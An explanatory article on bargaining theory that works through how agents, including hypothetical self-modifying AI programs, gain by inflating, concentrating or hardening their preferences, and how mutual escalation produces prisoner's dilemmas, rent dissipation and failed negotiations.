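# Arms races in preference intensity: what happens when every agent strengthens its own preferences

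## What does it mean to strengthen one's own preferences, and why would an agent do it?

An arms race in preference intensity can arise whenever several agents, such as people, firms, states or computer programs, make a decision together that depends on how strong each agent's preferences are. Each agent then has a reason to strengthen its own preferences, or to become less willing to accept half of what it wants. The decision usually moves toward an agent that does this alone, but if all the agents do it, their relative influence may stay roughly the same while the decision gets worse for every one of them.

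Most of the relevant theory comes from the economics of bargaining, research on why people appoint others to negotiate for them, and evolutionary models of where preferences come from. Writers on AI took up the subject later, because a program that can rewrite its own code might also be able to change its own preferences.

### Utility functions and three rules for combining them

A utility function describes numerically what an agent prefers and how strongly. The usual kind, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is based on choices between gambles. If someone finds a guaranteed cup of coffee as good as a coin toss between tea and nothing, then the utility of coffee is halfway between the utilities of tea and nothing. Such choices determine only the ratios of the differences between utilities. You can therefore multiply every utility by ten, or add a hundred to each, and still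 describe the same agent, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

Suppose that two partners, Ada and Ben, are founding a firm and have three matters to settle: the site of the office, the choice of director and the name. Each matter goes wholly to one of them. If they cannot agree there is no firm, and each gets 0. Bargaining theorists call what each agent gets without a deal the disagreement point. This is what each partner gains by winning each matter, and the gains simply add up:

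| | Site | Director | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 5 |

An aggregation rule turns several agents' utility functions into one decision. The simplest, the plain weighted sum, multiplies each agent's utility by a weight, adds the results, and chooses the outcome with the largest total. With equal weights, each matter goes to the agent who assigns it the larger number. Ada gets the site, Ben gets the director and the name, and the total is 5 + 9 = 14.

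The plain sum needs a common unit, which choices between gambles do not supply. One option is to impose one. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice lead to a single rule, relative utilitarianism, which rescales each utility function to run from 0 to 1 and then maximises the sum. Pivato (2007) studied the same rule as a solution to bargaining problems in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*. Ada's and Ben's utility functions both run from 0 (losing everything) to 10 (winning everything), so relative utilitarianism divides both by 10 and reaches the same decision as the plain sum.

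The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, does without a common unit altogether. It picks the deal with the largest product of the agents' gains over disagreement. Here that is again the site for Ada and the rest for Ben, at 5 × 9 = 45. The runner-up, in which Ada also gets to choose the director, comes to 8 × 5 = 40. (Nash's theory also allows lotteries over deals. With them Ada would get the director with a probability of 7/24.)

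### Inflation, concentration and hardening

Ada ends with 5 under all three rules. She also wants the director, which would raise her to 8 and lower Ben from 9 to 5. Three changes to her own utility function could get her there.

Inflation means multiplying the whole function so that it counts for more in a sum. If Ada doubles her numbers to 10, 6 and 4, she beats Ben on the director by 6 to 4. If she triples them, she also wins on the name.

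Concentration means moving intensity from some issues to others while the total stays fixed. Ada wins the site by 5 to 1, far more than she needs. If she shifts two points from the site to the director, her numbers become 3, 5 and 2, and she wins both.

Hardening means lowering the value one places on compromises until they are no better than disagreement. If Ada assigns a value of 0 to every package that lacks either the site or the director, the product for the old deal falls from 45 to 0, and Nash's rule selects the runner-up, whose product is 40.

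| Ada's change | Plain sum | Relative utilitarianism | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (all numbers doubled) | moves | no effect | no effect |
| Concentration (two points from site to director) | moves | moves | moves |
| Hardening (nothing acceptable without site and director) | moves | moves | moves |

So of the items in the table, rescaling protects only against inflation. Relative utilitarianism fixes the length of each agent's scale but lets the agent choose where on that scale the outcomes sit. Ignoring scale also has a drawback, because an agent who really does have ten times as much at stake gets no extra weight.

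Inflation would not change any choice Ada makes alone, because a multiplied function describes the same agent. Concentration and hardening would change her choices, and they can also fail. If Ada took all five points off the site, she would lose it. If she held out for all three matters, every package would have a product of zero, so Nash's rule would give no basis for choosing among them.

The Nash solution is immune to one kind of exaggeration, though people often describe it as immune to exaggeration in general. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes how the rule in effect sorts utility functions into classes. Two functions belong to the same class if changing the unit or zero point turns one into the other. Swapping functions within a class never changes the outcome, but swapping across classes does. The result depends on the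 function's shape, particularly how an agent values a middling outcome compared with a very good one.

The shape of an agent's utility function can affect its share in a bargain. Suppose two agents split a cake to maximize the product of their utilities. One values her share, *x*, at exactly *x*, and the other values his share, 1 − *x*, at its square root, so the first slices matter most to him. The product *x*√(1 − *x*) is largest at *x* = 2/3, so he gets a third of the cake. If his utility were linear like hers, they would split it evenly. He values half a cake at about 0.71 of a whole one, but with linear utility he would value it at 0.5, so he would gain from a mild form of hardening that made him value half a cake less. Economists usually interpret the curve as risk aversion, and INET doubts that there is any good moral reason for a rule to reward people for being less risk-averse. The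 reward also gives an agent that can choose the shape of its utility function an incentive to become less risk-averse.

### Why making oneself worse off can pay

An agent could profit by thinking less of deals it would otherwise have been glad to accept. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000, a price the seller would take if he had to. Any price between the seller's minimum and $20,000 leaves both better off than no sale. Each knows that the other would retreat if pressed, so nothing in the situation determines the price.

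Now the buyer makes an enforceable and public bet with a third party. Under the bet, he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $17,000 he would have been $3,000 ahead without the bet, but with it he would be $2,000 behind. He therefore does better to walk away from any price above $16,000. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, so he sells, and the buyer comes out $4,000 ahead without paying the forfeit. In this report's terms, the buyer has hardened, meaning that a range of compromises that were once acceptable to him now fall below the disagreement point.

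Schelling also described a version that fails. The buyer likes the house because it is near his business, and he could move the business away so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him. He would then get it for $16,000 but gain nothing, because the move makes the house he buys less valuable to him. The bet works because it lowers his payoff only in outcomes that won't happen. An agent gains by reducing its own payoffs only if the reduction doesn't apply to the outcome it ends up with.

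The seller must also see the commitment and believe it. If he has already bound himself to $19,000, there will be no sale. The commitment must hold too, and a bet is rather weak in this respect, as Schelling pointed out, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. If the buyer had actually changed what he wanted, the seller would have nobody to pay off.

Schelling's examples include union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 and work up their members to regard anything much below $2 as a failure, so that management can see that the leaders could not accept less even if they wished to. He admitted that an observer can seldom tell a calculated use of the tactic from an intuitive or accidental one, so it is hard to say how often people do this deliberately. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school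 from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, and that he then saw it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

### Lying, delegating and really changing

Ada can bargain with a hardened utility function without adopting it herself. She can misreport, claiming preferences she does not have, or appoint a delegate, an agent with different preferences who bargains for her. She can also modify herself so that the new function becomes her own.

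A good deal of formal theory on misreporting studies distortion games, in which agents choose which utility functions to report to a fixed aggregation rule. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied misreporting under Nash's bargaining theory in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) analysed a game in which two agents divide several goods. Each agent reports a utility function and a rule for breaking ties, and the bargaining solution for the reported functions determines the division. The functions must be increasing and concave, meaning that more is always better and that an extra unit never adds more than the one before it. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel set up the same kind of game for any number of agents under relative utilitarianism.

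Schelling distinguished two sources of a delegate's bargaining strength. The delegate may have instructions that nobody can change in time, like a government negotiating under a law that the legislature will not meet again to amend. Or the delegate may have incentives of its own. An insurance company settling a claim out of court can threaten to sue more convincingly than the motorist could, because it has a reputation to maintain for the next accident. With software, an owner whose ideal amount of something is 6 could also launch a program whose ideal is 12, and which will come down to 6 in return for concessions on another matter.

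Genuine self-modification has the least evidence of the three because people are not very good at it. Even the buyer's bet changes his incentives without changing his tastes.

Still, results about one route can apply to the others, because an aggregation rule responds only to the functions it receives. If Ada's hardened function wins her the director, it would do so whether she is lying, has hired someone who really feels that way, or has come to feel that way herself. A theorem that presenting one function gives an agent a better outcome than another in a given distortion game therefore also holds for delegates and self-modification, as long as everyone else behaves the same and the same functions are available.

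Those two provisos make the inference doubtful. Other people do not respond to a lie as they do to a fact. Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false, and that a shrewd negotiator may have trouble seeming as obstinate as someone who really is. A liar can only assert her limit, while an agent who binds or changes herself makes the limit real. The available functions may also differ. Sobel's agents may present only increasing, concave ones, so they cannot flatly refuse every intermediate share, and it is unclear whether a program rewriting its own goals would face the same restriction.

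The routes also differ in their later consequences. A liar who meets an equally stubborn opponent can back down, and she still acts on her old preferences after the deal. A principal can sometimes recall a delegate. An agent that has modified itself may not want to reverse the change, and it will carry its new preferences into decisions unrelated to the bargain. Findings about misreporting are therefore decent evidence of which way self-modification would push a decision, but much weaker evidence of the eventual outcome.

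### A test for aggregation rules

In July 2009, a writer using the name cousin_it posted *Fairness and Geometry* on the discussion forum LessWrong, asking how AI programs that can read one another's code should settle on a fair outcome. The writer tentatively proposed weighting each player's utility inversely to the range of gains open to that player among the efficient outcomes (those where no player can be made better off without hurting another), then maximising the weighted sum. This is close to relative utilitarianism.

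A comment underneath proposed a property that such a rule ought to have. Since AIs can modify themselves, no player should be able to get a better outcome for itself by modifying its utility function ahead of time. In symbols, let *F* be the rule, *u*ᵢ the function that player *i* starts with, and *u*₋ᵢ the functions of all the others. Then for every function *v*ᵢ that the player might adopt instead,

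*u*ᵢ(*F*(*u*ᵢ, *u*₋ᵢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*F*(*v*ᵢ, *u*₋ᵢ)).

Economists call the corresponding property for misreporting strategy-proofness.

The rule in the post fails the test, as the commenter shows. A player can lower the value it places on its best outcome, which narrows its range and so increases its weight. Suppose a deal is worth 6 to a player whose best outcome is worth 10 and whose worst is worth 0. After rescaling, the deal counts for 0.6. If the player lowers the value of its best outcome to 8, the same deal counts for 0.75. The player has inflated most of its utility function by valuing its best outcome less, even though the rule was meant to prevent inflation.

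A reply accepted the point but did not consider it very serious, because games with room for mutual gain are typically open to the kind of self-handicapping Schelling described. That description seems right. None of the three rules above passes the test either, as Ada's changes show. A rule that ignored everybody's preferences would pass trivially, so passing is not enough to make a rule satisfactory, and how much else to give up for it is a design question. The test also assumes that the other players' functions stay fixed. If they can change theirs too, each player's best change depends on what the others have done.

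Both sides of the inequality use *u*ᵢ, the player's original preferences, which it had before changing them for strategic reasons. By this measure, Ada's hardening raises her result from 5 to 8, a gain of 3. Measured by her hardened preferences, the gain would be 8, because the old deal was worth 0. An agent that only doubled its utility function would be twice as well off in every outcome by the new function, although nothing else had changed. An agent deciding whether to change itself also has only its original preferences to decide with. One can doubt whether these should still be the standard after the agent has given them up, but from here on, gain and loss are measured by original preferences unless the text says otherwise.

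## What happens when everyone's preferences grow more intense?

Ada's changes paid off because Ben did nothing in reply. Suppose that both can now change, and that they have to settle what share of the firm's budget, *x*, to spend on advertising. Ada would like to spend nothing on it (*x* = 0) and Ben would like to spend everything on it (*x* = 1). Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and their own ideal, which is *x*² for Ada and (1 − *x*)² for Ben. The plain weighted sum then picks the share that makes

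*a*·*x*² + *b*·(1 − *x*)²

as small as possible, where *a* and *b* are the intensities that Ada and Ben present. The answer is *x* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

### Doubling as a prisoner's dilemma

If both intensities are 1, the partners spend half the budget on advertising and each loses 1/4. If Ada alone doubles hers, *x* falls to 1/3. By her original preferences she loses only 1/9, while Ben loses 4/9. If Ben doubles his too, *x* goes back to 1/2 and both lose 1/4 again, because *x* depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*.

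Mutual inflation would therefore be harmless here if it had no other effects. But it may add a loss, such as the effort of keeping up a pretence, a delegate's fee, or the trouble that new preferences cause in other decisions. *k* denotes this added loss. The table gives Ada's loss first and Ben's second.

| | Ben stays as he is | Ben doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ada stays as she is | 1/4, 1/4 | 4/9, 1/9 + *k* |
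| Ada doubles | 1/9 + *k*, 4/9 | 1/4 + *k*, 1/4 + *k* |

If Ben stays as he is, doubling saves Ada 1/4 − 1/9 = 5/36, before the cost *k*. If Ben doubles, it saves her 4/9 − 1/4 = 7/36. So whenever *k* is below 5/36 (about 0.14), Ada does better to double whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. Both then double and lose 1/4 + *k* each, when they would have lost only 1/4 each if neither had doubled. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The partners waste the whole cost, because the advertising budget ends up the same.

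Ada gains more from doubling her preferences if Ben has doubled his than if he hasn't. If *k* is between 5/36 and 7/36, she would double only if she expected Ben to. Two outcomes can then last, one where both double and one where neither does, and which one they get depends on what they expect of each other. If *k* is above 7/36, neither doubles.

A one-sided change does harm even when it carries no penalty of its own. When only Ada doubles the strength of her preference, the partners' combined loss rises from 1/2 to 5/9, because Ben loses more than she gains. If the penalty for doubling (*k*) is below 1/18, their combined loss is lower when Ben retaliates by doubling too than when he does nothing.

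These calculations apply to lies, delegates and self-modification, but *k* probably differs a good deal between them. For a lie, *k* may be close to zero, in which case universal exaggeration does little damage in this example.

### How far inflation goes

After both partners double the intensity of their preferences, the ratio between their intensities is unchanged. Each would therefore gain as much from a second doubling as from the first, and if the drawbacks are also the same, each has just as much reason to double again. The race stops only if the drawbacks of extra intensity grow relative to the gains.

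Suppose that each unit of intensity costs *c* and that the agents can choose any amount. To keep the algebra short, let them compete for a prize worth 1, which the rule divides in proportion to their intensities. Ada's payoff is then

*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *c*·*a*.

Her share rises with her intensity at a rate of *b*/(*a* + *b*)², so she stops raising her intensity where this rate equals *c*. Ben faces the same problem and chooses the same intensity. Setting *a* = *b* gives 1/(4*a*) = *c*, or *a* = 1/(4*c*). Each partner therefore spends *c* × 1/(4*c*) = 1/4, and together they use up half the prize. They still divide the prize equally, but each is left with 1/4 instead of a possible 1/2.

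The unit cost *c* does not affect this waste. If *c* fell to a tenth of its value, both agents would make their preferences ten times as intense and waste just as much. (In the advertising example, squared losses lead to the same intensity, 1/(4*c*), so each partner loses 1/4 from the compromise and another 1/4 from the race.) If *c* is zero, the race has no equilibrium, because greater intensity always brings a larger share. A cap on intensity would stop the race, and with *c* at zero both agents would go straight to the cap and waste nothing.

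Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980 to study people who spend money competing for favours. They call the loss rent dissipation, which Dickson describes as the total cost of competing relative to the value of the prize. With *n* identical agents, the same calculation gives a loss of (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, which grows with the number of agents, from two thirds with three agents to nine tenths with ten.

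The exact share of the prize lost depends on the formula. In the classic Tullock contest with linear costs, the share is the same for large and small prizes. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) contrasts this with a model in which many agents compete, chance affects who wins, and the cost of effort rises with its square. In that model, the share lost grows with the prize and can exceed 100%. A loss of half therefore illustrates how bad a race can be, but it isn't an estimate for preference races in general.

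The loss is also larger if the decision is all or nothing, as with the post of director under the plain sum. No fixed pair of intensities is then stable, because the loser could either slightly outspend the winner or spend nothing. Two equal agents would have to randomise how much they spend. If Ben is equally likely to spend any amount from nothing up to the full value of the post, Ada wins with probability *s* by spending a fraction *s* of that value, so she breaks even on average whatever she spends. If Ada randomises in the same way, the two together spend the entire value of the post on average. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, two such contestants together spend more than the prize is worth exactly half the time, and very many contestants do so about 44% of the time.

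Equal agents get equal shares of a divisible prize, but unequal ones don't. If Ada gives up half as much as Ben for each unit of intensity, she ends up twice as intense as he is and takes two thirds of the prize. She would take the same two thirds if they gave up the same amount per unit and she really had twice as much at stake. When agents have to give something up to intensify their preferences, the outcome therefore carries some information about real stakes, which a rule that ignores scale discards. But we can't tell from the outcome whether the winner cared more or just found it easier to change.

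### Fixing the total

Relative utilitarianism prevents inflation but still allows concentration. Dhillon and Mertens start from the premise that we can't say one person prefers something more strongly than another does without also considering other alternatives. How much Ada seems to want the director therefore depends on how much she seems to want everything else.

In the earlier example, Ada's true weights for the site, the director and the name are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after rescaling. Suppose Ben's are now 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If both present their true weights, Ada gets the site, Ben gets the name, and a coin toss settles the director. Each expects 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65.

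Ada can do better by presenting 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. She still beats Ben on the site, by 0.3 to 0.2, and she now wins the director as well. She gets 0.8 by her original preferences, while Ben falls to 0.5. If Ben replies with the mirror image, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, they tie on the director again and both go back to 0.65.

But the contest continues from there, as the next table shows. The partners take turns choosing a best reply to what the other is presenting, with weights in tenths. Gains are measured by the partners' original preferences.

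| | Ada presents | Ben presents | Ada's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Ada concentrates | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ben mirrors her | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Ada replies | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ben replies | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ada replies | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
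| Ben replies | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Until the last row, the partners only pass the director back and forth, and their combined gain stays at 1.3. In the last row, Ada has put so much weight on the director that she has almost none left for the site. Ben gives up on the director and takes the site, which is worth 0.2 to him and 0.5 to her, so the combined gain drops to 1.0. The example includes no penalty for changing preferences, so the whole loss comes from the site going to Ben, who wants it less.

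This is a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders each divide a fixed army among several battlefields, and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. In *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum colonel Blotto games*, Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2012) let the commanders value the battlefields differently, as Ada and Ben value the issues differently. They showed that some valuations allow a stable pair of fixed allocations, and worked out which ones.

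Ada and Ben's case isn't one of them if they can divide their weight as finely as they like. As long as Ada puts any weight on the site, Ben has enough to beat her on the other two issues and get 0.8. Ada can do the same to him as long as he puts any weight on the name. They can't both get 0.8, because there is only 1.3 to share. If either puts no weight on their favourite issue, one of them can still do better by changing their weights. The distortion game that Sobel studied under the same rule has stable outcomes, so the endless cycling comes from this set-up and isn't a general fault of relative utilitarianism.

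Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2015) tested their version in the laboratory, using games that do have stable allocations. In some of these games, a player in equilibrium commits less to a battlefield they value more, much as Ada put more weight on the director than on the site. Few participants played the equilibrium at first, but they learned a good deal during the experiment. Departures from equilibrium raised the players' total payoff, which suggests that the group did worse as its members got better at the game. The experiment is closest to misreporting, since participants chose how to spread a fixed budget and did not change what they valued.

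### When the decision itself gets worse

In the advertising example, the rule weighs Ada only against Ben, so equal increases cancel. They may not cancel if the rule also weighs both of them against something else, such as money. *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Besley and Coate, 1999; revised version published 2003) analyses a case of this kind, in which regions pay for local projects out of a common budget and voters choose who represents them. The result concerns the representatives, and the voters' own preferences don't change.

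A simple version shows how it works. It uses the form of the 2003 model that Simpson (2020), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, a set of course slides, lays out. Two identical regions each want a local good, such as roads. An amount *g* of it is worth *m*·ln(*g*) to the region's typical voter, where *m* measures the taste for roads. Each unit costs 1, and the regions split the total bill equally. Region 1's typical voter therefore gets

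*m*·ln(*g*₁) − (*g*₁ + *g*₂)/2.

Each region sends a delegate, and the two delegates choose the amounts that maximise the sum of their own utilities. If their tastes are *t*₁ and *t*₂, that sum is

*t*₁·ln(*g*₁) + *t*₂·ln(*g*₂) − *g*₁ − *g*₂,

which is largest when *g*₁ = *t*₁ and *g*₂ = *t*₂. In other words, each region gets as much road as its own delegate's taste calls for.

If the delegates share their voters' taste, each region gets *m* and pays *m*, and no other plan would give the two regions a higher total net benefit. But region 1 can gain by sending a delegate who is keener on roads, since region 2 pays half of whatever this adds. Region 1's voters want the *t*₁ that maximises *m*·ln(*t*₁) − (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2. Raising *t*₁ benefits them at the rate *m*/*t*₁ and costs them at the rate 1/2, so they choose *t*₁ = 2*m*.

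The choice doesn't depend on *t*₂, and region 2's voters reason the same way, so both regions send delegates with twice their own taste, and spending doubles. Each region's benefit rises by *m*·ln(2), or about 0.69*m*, but its bill rises by *m*, so each loses about 0.31*m*. If only region 1 had done this, it would have gained about 0.19*m* and region 2 would have lost 0.5*m*. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but here appointing the delegates is free, and the regions lose because they build too many roads.

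The effect depends on which part of the utility function grows. If the delegates had doubled their whole functions, they would have cared twice as much about money too. One region doing this alone would get 4*m*/3 of road and leave the other with 2*m*/3. If both did it, each would be back at *m*, as in the advertising example. The damage arises because the delegates care more about roads but no more about the taxes that pay for them, so they agree on a larger budget at the expense of the people they represent.

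The race stops because each region pays part of the bill for what it adds, but this restraint weakens as the number of regions grows. With *n* regions sharing the bill, each pays only 1/*n* of what it adds, so it sends a delegate with a taste of *n*·*m*. Three regions would each lose about 0.9*m*, and ten would each lose about 6.7*m*, assuming they could find delegates with tastes that strong.

### How much depends on spillovers and the legislature

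Besley and Coate's own model adds two features to the simple version. The first is that people may benefit from the other region's projects. A spillover parameter *k* runs from 0, where people care only about their own region's good, to 1/2, where they care equally about both. With spillovers alone added, the simple version gives delegates a taste of 2*m*[(1 − *k*)² + *k*²]. This is 2*m* without spillovers, 1.25*m* at *k* = 1/4, and *m* at *k* = 1/2. The more the regions want the same things, the less either gains by sending a delegate with stronger preferences.

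Spillovers also make joint decisions more useful, since regions that decide alone ignore the benefits to other regions. Besley and Coate found that, for identical regions, the shared budget is better above some level of spillovers, about 0.24 in the simple version, and worse below it. The economist Wallace Oates had earlier found that identical regions never lose by centralising, but he assumed a benevolent planner and left out the choice of delegates.

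The doubling of tastes also requires a cooperative legislature, one that maximises the representatives' joint utility. Besley and Coate also considered a legislature in which one representative, chosen by chance, decides for both regions. A representative there affects the decision only when in charge, so voters choose someone who shares their taste and will decide as they would. They have no incentive to choose someone with stronger preferences, because the legislature no longer weighs the representatives' preferences against each other. The outcome is hardly better, since without spillovers the region in charge builds 2*m* of road for itself and none for the other.

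The exact doubling comes from the later model's linear treatment of money. In the 1999 version, each extra unit of private consumption is worth less than the one before, and *m* lies between 0 and 1. Without spillovers, the delegates' taste is then 2*m*/(1 + *m*), so voters who would like to spend a fifth of their income on public goods end up spending a third. *The Political Economy of (De)centralization with Complementary Public Goods* (Cheikbossian, 2016) keeps the linear treatment of money but allows the two regions' goods to be substitutes or complements. Its formula still gives 2*m* when there are no spillovers and the regions share all costs.

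Regions that differ can also choose delegates whose tastes move in opposite directions. At the highest level of spillovers, both regions' voters want equal amounts of the two goods but may disagree about how much. If one region's ideal is 1 unit of each and the other's is 2, honest delegates would settle on 1.5. The thriftier region gains by sending a delegate with a lower taste for public goods, and the other by sending one with a higher taste, until the thriftier region's delegate sees no value in public goods. The other region then appoints a delegate with a taste of 4, twice its own voters' taste, and gets exactly the 2 units of each good it wanted. It can do this because tastes in the model can't fall below zero, while its own delegate's taste can still rise.

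Sometimes every region wants a delegate who cares less. Dur and Roelfsema (2004), in *Why Does Centralisation Fail to Internalise Policy Externalities?*, added costs that the regions cannot share, such as casualties in a joint peacekeeping mission. If these costs are large enough, each region sends a delegate who is reluctant to act, hoping the other will carry more of the burden, and both do too little. Lorz and Willmann (2004), in *On the Endogenous Allocation of Decision Powers in Federal Structures*, similarly found that when representatives negotiate over which policies to centralise and how to divide the costs, voters choose people who dislike public spending because this lowers their own region's share of the bill. In all these models, whether voters choose delegates who care more or less depends on who pays. Dur and Roelfsema, like Cheikbossian, work out cost-sharing rules that would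 remove the incentive to do either.

Stronger preferences on every side can even help. Cheikbossian also looked at regions that decide separately and pay for themselves, which tends to produce too little of anything that benefits both. Their efforts may complement each other, as when each region builds part of a dike around an island that is only as safe as the dike's lowest point. An eager delegate in one region then encourages the other region to do more, so each appoints someone keener than its own voters, and the outcome moves closer to the best one. The extra enthusiasm helps because the regions were doing too little to begin with, which was not the case under a shared budget without spillovers.

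These theoretical results show what voters have reason to do if they understand the legislature and know the candidates' tastes. Dur and Roelfsema point to the common complaint that the European Union does too much in some areas and makes little progress on matters like asylum and the environment, where coordination would help more. Their model could explain that pattern, but so could other things, such as logrolling among representatives who share their voters' tastes. The delegates in these models also always reach an agreement. Dur and Roelfsema note that voters would have further reasons to misrepresent their preferences under Nash bargaining, particularly if the delegates' tastes also affected what happens when talks fail.

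## What happens when everyone refuses to compromise?

The delegates in those models always reach a deal, even if it is a bad one. If every agent strengthens its preferences, they may reach no deal. But doing so is tempting, because an agent that does it alone can often get almost anything it wants.

### How one agent can choose the deal

*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) considers two players who report their utility functions to a bargaining rule. For the standard rules, Armstrong called an outcome admissible if both players prefer it to the disagreement point. He showed that a player who knows the other's preferences, and can lie about her own, can make the rule select any admissible outcome.

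The proof is short. The player chooses the admissible outcome she wants and lowers the value she reports for every other admissible outcome until she appears to like none of them more than disagreement. The rule selects only outcomes that both players appear to prefer to disagreement, and the one she chose is now the only one left.

Suppose that Ada and Ben have three possible deals:

| | Worth to Ada | Worth to Ben |
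|---|---|---|
| Ada's favourite | 4 | 1 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 |
| Ben's favourite | 1 | 4 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

If both are honest, the Nash bargaining solution picks the compromise, because its product of utilities is 9 and each favourite's is only 4. If Ada reports 0 for the compromise and for Ben's favourite, the products become 4 for her own favourite and 0 for the other two deals, so she gets 4 and Ben gets 1. Ben still does better than with no deal, and if he believes her, he may think he bargained well. Armstrong warns that an honest player may end up with barely more than the disagreement point and be pleased about it.

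The lie has to be bigger if the rule can also choose lotteries, as Nash's can. With the reports above, Nash's rule would give Ada's favourite a probability of 2/3 and Ben's favourite 1/3. Under her original preferences, that lottery is worth 3 to Ada, no more than the compromise she would get by reporting honestly. To get her favourite for certain, she has to report −4 or lower for the compromise and −8 or lower for Ben's favourite, so she must appear to dislike Ben's favourite at least twice as much as she likes her own.

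Armstrong extended the argument to two other rules. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most that each could hope for, which in the example is again the compromise, at three quarters each. Ada's favourite outcome gives Ben only a quarter of his best, so to get it chosen she must make it seem to give her only a quarter of hers, by claiming to value highly some outcome that Ben would never accept. Armstrong found this failure the most disappointing, because the rule is designed to be fair rather than to maximise anything, and the liar still chooses the outcome.

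He proposed the other rule himself. It rescales each player's utility by how much that player would give up to control the other, as *Gains from trade* explains. It sometimes leaves a player below the disagreement point, so a liar has even more outcomes to choose from.

Fixing the disagreement point from outside, instead of calculating it from the players' reports, does not help either. A follow-up post, *lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem*, widened the result to every rule that considers only the disagreement point and the two utility functions. The liar works out which partner would have led the rule to the outcome he wants, and claims to be that partner. Choosing a rule therefore only settles which outcomes a liar can pick from. (Some rules offer him nothing worth lying for, such as drawing lots for who decides everything, but they also give up much of the gain from trade.)

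The argument assumes that the liar knows the other player's preferences, that the other player is honest, and that the liar can report any function. In the distortion games of Crawford and Varian and of Sobel, which allow only some functions, both players can lie and still reach an efficient outcome.

In the example, whether Ada should hold out for her favourite depends on what she knows about Ben. If she thinks there is a probability *r* that he would rather have no deal than accept it, holding out is worth 4(1 − *r*) to her. The compromise is worth 3, so she gains by holding out only if *r* is below 1/4. Armstrong left open whether lying is still rational when a player doesn't know the other's preferences. He also asked whether small lies lead to small changes in the outcome, and whether rounds of lying and counter-lying would reach an equilibrium.

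### Two hardened agents

Armstrong expected that if both players lie in this way, they will end at the disagreement point unless one outcome is best for both. Ada and Ben have different favourites, and each rules out everything else, so no deal is left that both would accept.

The next table shows the results measured by each agent's original preferences, with Ada's result listed first. The results are for a case where both agents decide at the same time, neither can back down later, and the rule chooses a single deal rather than a lottery.

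| | Ben stays flexible | Ben hardens |
|---|---|---|
| Ada stays flexible | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ada hardens | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben is flexible, Ada does better to harden and get 4. If he has hardened, she does better to stay flexible and get 1 rather than nothing. This game is called Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. The doubling example was a prisoner's dilemma, because each partner did better by doubling no matter what the other did, as long as doubling had little downside.

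Chicken has two stable outcomes in which one agent hardens and the other gives in. The combined gain is then 5 instead of 6, so hardening mainly changes how the gain is divided. Each agent wants to be the one who hardens, and if they have no way to settle who does, they may both randomise. Let *h* be the probability that Ben hardens. Ada then expects 3(1 − *h*) + *h* = 3 − 2*h* from staying flexible and 4(1 − *h*) from hardening. The two are equal at *h* = 1/2, and the same calculation applies to Ben.

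Each agent hardens its preferences half the time, so both do in a quarter of negotiations, and those negotiations fail. Each agent gets 2 on average, compared with 3 if both were flexible. Together they lose 2, of which 1.5 comes from failed negotiations and 0.5 from deals in which one side gives in.

The agents could also harden less. Suppose Ada values the compromise at 1 and Ben's favourite at 0.5. Her favourite then wins against a flexible Ben, with a product of 4, compared with 3 for the compromise and 2 for his favourite. If Ben does the same, the two favourites tie at 2, and a coin toss between them gives each agent 2.5 on average. This milder hardening puts them back in a prisoner's dilemma, with a fairly small loss of 0.5 each.

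But a fully hardened agent beats a partly hardened one and gets 4. Once partial hardening is available, it is never worse for an agent than staying flexible, and it is often better. The remaining choice between partial and full hardening is again Chicken, but each agent gets 2.5 instead of 3 when both show restraint. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent hardens fully 60% of the time, 36% of negotiations fail, and each agent expects 1.6. This example gives one answer to Armstrong's question about lying and counter-lying. Agents still tell the extreme lie when a milder one is available, and having the milder one makes the average result worse. The answer to his question about small lies is also discouraging here. If Ada lowers her value for the compromise from 3 to 2, the decision stays the same, but a somewhat larger lie can switch it to her favourite.

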